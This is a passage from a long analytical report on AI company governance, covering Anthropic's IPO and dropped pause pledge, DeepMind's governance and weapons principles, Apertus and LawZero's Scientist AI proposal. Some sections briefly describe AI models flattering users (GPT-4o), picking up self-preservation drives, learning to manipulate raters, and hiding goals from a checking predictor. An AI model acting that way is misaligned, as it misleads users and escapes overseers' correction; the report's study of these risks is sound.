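Anthropic sold most of the 980 million shares in its initial public offering, at $83 each, and existing holders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including extra shares for the underwriters and a private sale of $26 billion to seven technology companies. The seven, which include Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, received Class N shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to the holders who sold.

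Much of this will go on computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and future commitments of $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, paying for them would take more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic has planned for its revenue to keep growing fast.

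It could nevertheless afford a short delay. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, so the new money would bring the total to about $250 billion. Losing a quarter's revenue would use up about 7% of that. Stopping for several years would be much harder, because the company would still have to pay for computers it had ordered expecting to sell what they produced. These commitments are more likely than shareholders' votes to create a commercial incentive that could overwhelm Anthropic's mission.

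Anthropic has tried to direct some of the gains to the public. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which can donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $70 billion. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Their Class A holdings alone were worth about $20 billion each, so the pledges would cover some $112 billion in total.

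These pledges are enormous, but they affect what happens to the profits more than how Anthropic earns them. A founder who plans to give $16 billion to charity and keep about $4 billion still has a reason to want the shares to rise. The pledges do weaken the suspicion that the founders talk about humanity in order to get rich, since they could have kept everything. But they don't reduce the founders' control, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, as Lichtenberg notes. Giving shares to charity doesn't always mean giving up the votes either. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

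The listed company has also promised to publish a yearly account of its public benefit, which is more than Delaware requires. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The report closes with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic still chose the five goals it judges itself by, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved.

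### Would it stop alone?

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy allowed for a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

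This follows from the founding argument. If a careful company does good only by staying at the frontier, leaving would waste its influence. But critics can fairly object that the same reasoning would excuse almost anything. As long as one less careful rival remains, Anthropic can justify training the next model, and the case for continuing gets stronger as its rivals become less careful. The old promise was valuable because it set a point where this reasoning would stop applying.

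By October 2026, Dario Amodei was arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier", meaning that developers should coordinate to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. The company would accept evaluators working inside it, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Its business plan depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In November it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety requirements.

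A company can sincerely want a rule that it won't follow alone. A factory owner who supports a limit on pollution might go bankrupt by installing expensive filters while competitors install none. But Anthropic could do more than ask everyone to stop, without stopping alone. It could promise to pause if named rivals did the same, and say how outsiders could check. Anthropic would give up nothing unless the rivals agreed, and by agreeing they could test whether it meant the promise. Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint pause at OpenAI that September, so at least one rival might have been willing to discuss it.

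Anthropic has defended carrying on by arguing that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful developers, and that safety practices need to be universal and backed by law. The strength of this defence depends mostly on whether Anthropic makes its rivals safer, for which the published safety policies are suggestive evidence at best. Anthropic has at least accepted some commercial losses for its principles, as in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. But being safer than its rivals would not make Anthropic safe, and it can hardly claim to be safe when its chief executive thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

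ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure to deliver profits will test the company's commitment. The listing has made Anthropic easier to check in one respect, because it must now tell investors about material risks and report its results regularly. If it plays down a danger in what it tells them, it can face lawsuits from investors who can afford to sue.

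### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it helps their business. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three versions of this suspicion. In the first, the companies want customers to think that a product capable of destroying humanity must be good at office work. In the second, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third, they want governments to decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI, which would shut out smaller competitors.

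Alexander considers all three clearly false. He first points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign on the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it of "gambling with our lives".

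Alexander also shows that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander's remaining argument is that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

Together, the first two arguments make it very hard to believe that companies invented the danger. They are weaker against the milder suspicion that companies sincerely believe in the danger and use that belief when it helps them. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracts researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere, and perhaps customers who want a supplier they can trust. Rules for frontier AI could also protect established companies from competition, even if the people who asked for the rules were honest.

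The prospectus is some evidence against the first version of the suspicion, that Anthropic used fear to sell itself. If it did, its warnings should have been strongest when it asked investors for $81 billion. Lichtenberg reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have a legal reason to disclose risks. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as routine, and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thinks it played the danger down quite a lot. So the commercial incentive may lead Anthropic to understate the danger to investors, rather than exaggerate it as cynics expect.

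## Google DeepMind: a public mission inside an ordinary corporation

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation each give people outside management a formal say over the company's mission. Google DeepMind has no such body. Its stated mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is similar to the other two companies' missions, but the lab belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. DeepMind's founders tried for years to change this arrangement and failed. The lab is a useful comparison because little except its owner's goodwill protects its mission.

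### What the founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. As part of the sale, the founders reportedly got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never published the board's membership, and outsiders know of no decision the board made.

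DeepMind's health business had more open oversight for a while. In 2016, the company appointed independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals and publish their findings. The reviewers could criticise the company publicly, but they had no power to keep the panel going, and it ended after Google began absorbing the health business in 2018.

Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders were negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reportedly argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

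Alphabet had a fair reason to refuse the founders' plan for independence, under which it might have kept paying for DeepMind's research while giving up control of the results. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders' best chance to insist on independence came before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Alphabet could reject DeepMind's restructuring without anyone's approval, whereas OpenAI's managers needed two attorneys general to accept theirs.

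In August 2026, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, a change Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. DeepMind may well have that autonomy now, but Google can withdraw it in a later reorganisation.

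### The weapons pledge

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed both commitments in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer listed uses it would refuse.

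Google may have had reasons other than money for this change. Many people believe that democracies need the best military AI, and a charity's board could have reached the same conclusion. But the change also let Google compete for contracts that its old principles had ruled out, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. No trustee or regulator had to approve the change. Turning Google into a public benefit corporation wouldn't have made much difference, since its directors could have said they had balanced the interests involved.

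A clause in the company's charter would have been harder to remove than a promise on a website. But Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could still have removed it.

Some staff kept objecting. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, *Time* reported. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, later resigned. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an online commentary, recounts Turner's failed attempt to stop Google from letting the American military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary calls this "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like it would happen.

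### What Google's profits paid for

The best argument for DeepMind's arrangement is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 and its code in July 2021, and within a year DeepMind and a European public research institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures online. Anyone, including drug companies, may use them for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

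Advertising revenue paid the scientists' salaries for years before they had results. Computing was a smaller obstacle, since the final training took about eleven days on 128 of Google's processor cores, far less computing than a frontier language model requires. The parent company mostly supplied a large, well-paid team that didn't need to sell anything.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment, largely with public money, and shared in an open archive. At the archive's estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost $17 billion. On the same day that DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a university group led by David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize, released a system that was nearly as accurate, although it drew on ideas DeepMind had presented the previous year. Google's money therefore probably brought the discovery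 forward, perhaps by several years, but others might have made it without Google.

DeepMind's weather forecasting followed a similar pattern. DeepMind trained its GraphCast model, published in 2023, on 39 years of records compiled by a European intergovernmental centre. The model could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the centre's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. DeepMind released it, so public forecasters could study it as they built their own.

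DeepMind has been less generous with work that competitors could use against Google or its sister companies.

| Work | What DeepMind shared | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | The model and a free database | Very little |
| GraphCast (2023) | The code and the trained model | Commercial use of the trained model |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | A free web service with a daily limit; six months later, the code, and the trained model for academics who applied | Commercial use |
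| Gemini, Google's main language model | Access as a product | The trained model and most details of how to build it |

AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. When it appeared, Alphabet also owned Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that had signed deals worth up to about $3 billion with Eli Lilly and Novartis. More than a thousand scientists complained that *Nature* had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. DeepMind then promised to release the code, so the pressure partly worked, but drug companies still couldn't use the system as they had used AlphaFold 2.

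The effect of rivalry is clearer in language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The policy protects Google's revenue, but it isn't clearly bad for the public, since a paper on how to build stronger models can also speed up the race to build them. Delaying a paper on a model's dangers would be harder to defend.

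These examples suggest that a commercial owner can be generous when a gift loses it little business. Google cannot take back the protein database, because its licence is permanent, but new gifts are less certain. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and Google's best released model trailed those of several competitors. Jumper had left for Anthropic in June, and two more of AlphaFold's creators had since left Google. A lab in that position has good reason to move its remaining scientists to work that will help it catch up.

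### Whether structure changes conduct

If special legal structures protect a mission, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave noticeably better than Google. Lévesque tested this in a November 2026 study by comparing each company's legal form with its conduct. She found all three moving "to the beat of the market".

Lévesque concludes that structure alone doesn't make companies keep their promises, and that stock market listings will weaken the mission further. But in *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary of the study, she explains that a listing also creates new ways to hold a company to its promises. Civil society groups can buy shares and campaign as shareholders, and securities law requires listed companies to account for themselves more fully.

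Both remedies have limits. Shareholder campaigns can embarrass Alphabet or Anthropic but can't outvote the founders of either. Securities law punishes misleading statements that matter to investors, but American courts often treat a phrase such as "benefit humanity" as too vague to mislead anyone. A specific claim, such as that the company tests every model in a certain way before release, gives a plaintiff a much stronger basis for a lawsuit if it is false. Campaigners might therefore do better to press companies for specific promises.

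### How missions drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for the way companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company refuses to enter a profitable but harmful business, and a bidder who would enter it offers 5% more than the market price for the shares. An investor with $10,000 of shares would gain $500 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone, but her shares have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth about $5 to her, so she sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins, even though they all would have preferred the company to stay as it was.

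Directors who fear such a bid may enter the harmful business themselves. Many also believe the law requires them to maximise share value, though Hart and Zingales disagree.

OpenAI and Anthropic built their structures to resist this kind of pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies gave shares to engineers and to suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, their shares were on course to nearly triple in value within a year.

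The Google employees who campaigned against Project Maven also received shares, yet they pushed the company away from a profitable contract. But one contract could hardly affect Alphabet's share price, whereas OpenAI's employees risked losing most of what their shares were worth. So staff may be more willing to defend a mission when doing so puts little of their own money at risk.

A company can't escape the problem by refusing to pay in this way, because a competitor will. Engineers who spoke to Nolan partly blamed DeepMind's losses on colleagues chasing shares in rivals that were about to go public. (They also mentioned aggressive poaching and frustration at falling behind in coding, and Jumper may have had quite different reasons.)

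The chapter considers two remedies:

- Companies could give staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers might take much longer to appear. Someone would also have to measure safety, and the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust.
- Companies could borrow from lenders who care about the mission and use the money to pay staff in cash. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which shrinks everyone else's stake.

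The bonds would give owners a financial reason to keep their promises. But finding enough lenders is difficult, just as OpenAI had difficulty finding enough donors. The chapter ends by advising citizens who believe AI is seriously dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Directors who answer to nobody

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree that people appointed to protect a mission may do too little, but also worry that they may do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to tie their pay to. They are "answerable to nobody but themselves" and may harm both investors and the mission.

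Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and lawsuits followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

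The financial damage is less certain. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the following months. The ice cream dispute can't account for the whole fall, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the same week as the announcement, and its attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business alarmed them six months later. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

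Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers left to found competitors. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the episode to show that the board was too weak. Both readings can be right, because the directors had enough legal power to start a crisis but too little practical power to prevail. This is a reason to give such directors smaller powers they can use often, such as delaying a model, rather than rely on the power to dismiss a chief executive.

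"Answerable to nobody" is also too strong for OpenAI today. Investors can't remove the foundation's directors, but California's attorney general can take the foundation to court and has done so. The phrase arguably fits Page and Brin better, since their votes let them overrule all other Alphabet shareholders, although they do bear part of any financial loss.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because its shareholders have an override, a "kill switch" that should discourage the trustees from going too far. But they wrote before the listing. If the switch survives, outside investors probably can't use it without the founders' support, so it protects investors less than Fried and Reiter suggest.

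### What three companies can show

Lévesque's three companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have a different structure, so any effect of structure is mixed up with their other differences. Google had a very profitable advertising business before it bought DeepMind, while Anthropic's founders left another lab to start their own. Anthropic kept restrictions on military use that Google had dropped, but that could be due to its founders' convictions as easily as to its trust. Comparing OpenAI before and after its restructuring avoids some of these problems, but the amount of money in AI grew enormously over the same period, and that could have changed the company's behaviour under any legal form.

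The choice of companies may also leave out some successes. If a developer's structure had led it to stop building frontier models in 2023, it would no longer be a leading AI company, so a study of leading companies would exclude it.

All three also compete for customers, staff and computing power. A structure that fails under that pressure might work well if every developer had to accept the same limits. Fried and Reiter point out that when one company gives up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, competitors with no one guarding a mission will rush to take it. Even a well-designed trust or foundation can't prevent that.

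## Apertus and LawZero: AI built without investors

Trusts and foundations are meant to protect a company's mission from its investors. Another approach is to do without investors, as OpenAI did in its first years as a charity. Two newer projects are trying this. Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions built and gave away. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that hopes to replace the usual design of AI systems with a safer one.

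### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which owns the Alps supercomputer. All three run mainly on public money. The board that oversees the federal universities is also supporting the wider Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028, and the initiative can use more than 20 million hours of GPU time a year on Alps. (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models.)

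The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger model. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to do them. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, training would cost roughly $11 million, excluding salaries and experiments.

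The team followed stricter data rules than most developers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team applied these refusals to older copies of the web too, so if a newspaper first blocked crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. It filtered out toxic text and personal information. It also used a training method, the Goldfish objective, that skips some tokens so that the model doesn't memorize whole passages. This worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

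The team published the trained model, the code, the chatbot's system prompt and the scripts that rebuild the training data. Anyone may use Apertus commercially. A user who suspects it has hidden instructions can download it and run it with no system prompt, whereas a user with the same suspicion about Grok has to trust xAI's list of prompts.

Openness makes faults easier to find but doesn't remove them. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

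### How well it works

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) cites an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, who estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. That would put it near the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, although Apertus came out a month after GPT-5. The article also reports that, by the Apertus team's own figures, the 70-billion-parameter model was well behind similarly sized open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public, though their data and code may not be) in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report much better results on multilingual tests, where Apertus matched or beat some of those models.

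Some of the gap comes from the data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and that this affects performance.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added support for images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It gave more useful answers than the previous version and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the available sources support every part of an answer.

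This is a problem for the view that the profit motive makes AI untruthful. Nobody trained Apertus to sell flights or keep subscribers, yet commercial models stuck more closely to their sources than Apertus did. Truthfulness also takes skill and computing power, and companies have more of both. However, the evidence comes from one agency, Liip, which blamed at least one wrong answer partly on its own search software.

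Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate documents, including migration files that it would rather not send to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (CSCS, 2026). Liip had not yet used it for a client.

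The developers are now looking for more feedback from users. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the privacy company Proton will share feedback that Lumo users volunteer. If the developers train Apertus carelessly on this feedback, it could start to flatter users, as GPT-4o did.

### LawZero's alternative to agents

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. He objects to how companies train commercial AI as well as to who owns it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to goals that no designer specified. Models first learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which teaches them to influence people.

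LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. Its core, a *Predictor*, would estimate the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. The design distinguishes whether someone made a claim from whether the claim is true.

Suppose a seller claims on its website that a supplement protects the heart. An ordinary language model trained on that page learns to write similar sentences. The Scientist AI's training data would record only that the website made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and that sellers would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Reading the website would raise the probability only to 10.5%, because the seller would probably have made the claim even if it were false. If a sound clinical trial then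 found a benefit, the probability would rise to 65%, assuming the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of finding one that didn't exist.

The second part of the design is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariance*. The consequences of the Predictor's answers may not affect its training. Developers may not reward it for ratings, clicks or sales, or choose between two versions by which does better after release. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as facts to explain. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal would break this rule, and so would El and Zou's training on customers' votes.

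The third part is a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if it answers, *p₁*, and if it stays silent, *p₀*. It withholds the answer when

*log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α*

where *α* is a threshold that people set. If answering would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would stay silent.

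A company that sells a chatbot has reasons to dislike this design. Users' reactions are among the company's most useful data, a product that often declines to answer loses customers, and companies also want agents that carry out tasks. Bengio has since extended the design so that separate software proposes actions and the Predictor checks them, and he thinks the new architecture need not cost more than current ones, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to a podcast interview.

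### What the safety argument leaves open

LawZero's main published result so far is a mathematical argument. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. They then show that

*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

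They expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many false reassurances that all fit together. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. If *C* were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

One objection is that goals could emerge anyway. A system that predicts people well has to model how they plan and deceive, and it might end up using those models to pursue goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would have to either make coordinated errors about harm, which training penalises, or reveal its plans in the written reasoning behind its estimates. They concede that it might hold beliefs that never appear in words, so their reply only partly answers the objection.

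No one has shown that the design can be built at full scale, either. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that sorts claims from facts must do, but they give no finished method for building it. Most human writing consists of claims, and the researchers assume without proof that the Predictor will learn to judge truth in fields where it has seen few direct measurements.

The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the agents that developers might build around the Predictor. A perfectly honest system could tell a poisoner the right dose, so the guardrail has to block harmful answers even when they are honest. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

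### LawZero's money and Bengio's appeal

LawZero began with about $30 million in donations and had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, when the Gates Foundation gave it a grant (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

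According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Yet two governments are now by far its largest known funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the money as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", so his government may eventually want a national product as well as a public good. In July 2026, LawZero also accepted donated computing from NVIDIA, which earns most of its money by selling chips to companies racing to develop AI. LawZero therefore still has funders with their own aims, even without investors, though this doesn't show that it has compromised its work.

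On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, profits and rivals, but rejects the argument that each must therefore get there first. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders but lacks time and people.

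Bengio admits that staff have good reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. Some have used that position to speak out. A month before his appeal, senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning about a race towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that same month.

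A harder problem for Bengio is that if the most careful researchers leave, the companies may replace them with less careful ones or do less safety work, and the race would continue. His appeal makes the most sense for engineers who make models more capable, because their departure would slow the companies down, and for safety staff whose work mainly helps products reach the market sooner. A joint threat to leave might achieve more than separate resignations, as it did for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

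People who leave also don't have to join LawZero, which has an obvious interest in recruiting. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR, which evaluates the companies' models from outside. Benton believes competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to spend too little on safety.

### A day of Anthropic's spending

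Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $17.6 billion. At that rate it would spend $70 billion a year, or $8 million an hour.

| Project | Approximate cost | Time in which Anthropic spends as much |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger Apertus model, at rental prices | $11 million | 80 minutes |
| A year of the Swiss AI Initiative's GPU time, at rental prices | $50 million | 6 hours |
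| The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero | $200 million | 1 day |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because Anthropic spends much of its money serving paying customers. But LawZero's money also has to last, and if it lasts three years, Anthropic will spend about 1,000 times as much as LawZero each year.

So neither project can train a model from scratch to compete with the best commercial ones. Bengio claims his design need not cost more than current methods, but a frontier model would still cost billions. He says LawZero has a plan to raise billions, though it hasn't yet done so. A large state could afford $70 billion a year, but no public programme for open or nonprofit AI comes close to that.

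### Sharing public computers

Governments can also buy computers and let many researchers use them. In January 2023, an American task force estimated that a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for academics would need $2.6 billion over six years. Each year of the programme would cost about as much as Anthropic now spends in two days. The federal government began a smaller pilot in 2024, partly using computing donated by companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. In 2025, California approved plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, but the work depends on funding from a later budget.

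The European Union has announced the largest sum, a €20 billion fund proposed in February 2025 for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private companies are to pay much of the cost, so the gigafactories won't be built without investors. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on a contest for new European laboratories and takes no shares in return. In July it chose ten finalists, which it wants to compete with the United States and China over the next decade (SPRIND, 2026). Any that succeed will probably need investors, and will add competitors to the AI race.

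Shared computers work well for research that needs far less computing power than a frontier model, such as testing commercial systems or repeating a company's safety experiments, but one large frontier training run would take the machines away from everyone else. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, and its community lead told Ibrahim that not everyone agrees with the allocation.

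### Does a public model need to lead?

Critics say public models can't keep up with commercial ones, and on present budgets they are right. The Apertus team doesn't dispute this, and Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The lag hardly matters to Ticino's migration office, because a translation that is good enough today will still be good enough when a commercial model improves.

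One advantage of trailing the frontier is that a model is safer to release openly. Bengio argued in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that open models speed up research and spread power, but that nobody can stop criminals from removing the safeguards of a dangerous one. Ibrahim (2026) writes in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that Apertus could already help both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. If a public model caught up with the frontier, its developers would have to reconsider the full openness that is now its main public benefit.

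A model that is less capable than the leading ones can still help its users, such as a translator in Ticino. It does much less for everyone else, because using it doesn't make Anthropic's or OpenAI's next model any safer. Researchers can inspect Apertus completely, but they won't find dangerous abilities in it that appear only in larger models.

The same objection is harder for LawZero to answer, because LawZero wants its Predictor to check other companies' agents. A Predictor much weaker than the agent it checks may fail to identify what the agent is planning. If it is overconfident, it will miss dangers. If it is as cautious as Bengio intends, it will block a lot of harmless work. A company that loses customers over this will be tempted to raise the threshold *α* or switch the guardrail off.

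## The Pentagon dispute and proposals for government ownership

Unlike LawZero, a government could make a company keep a guardrail, but it can also demand that the company remove one. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, and tried to shut the company out of government work when it refused.

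### What each side wanted

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't see how the military used the model.

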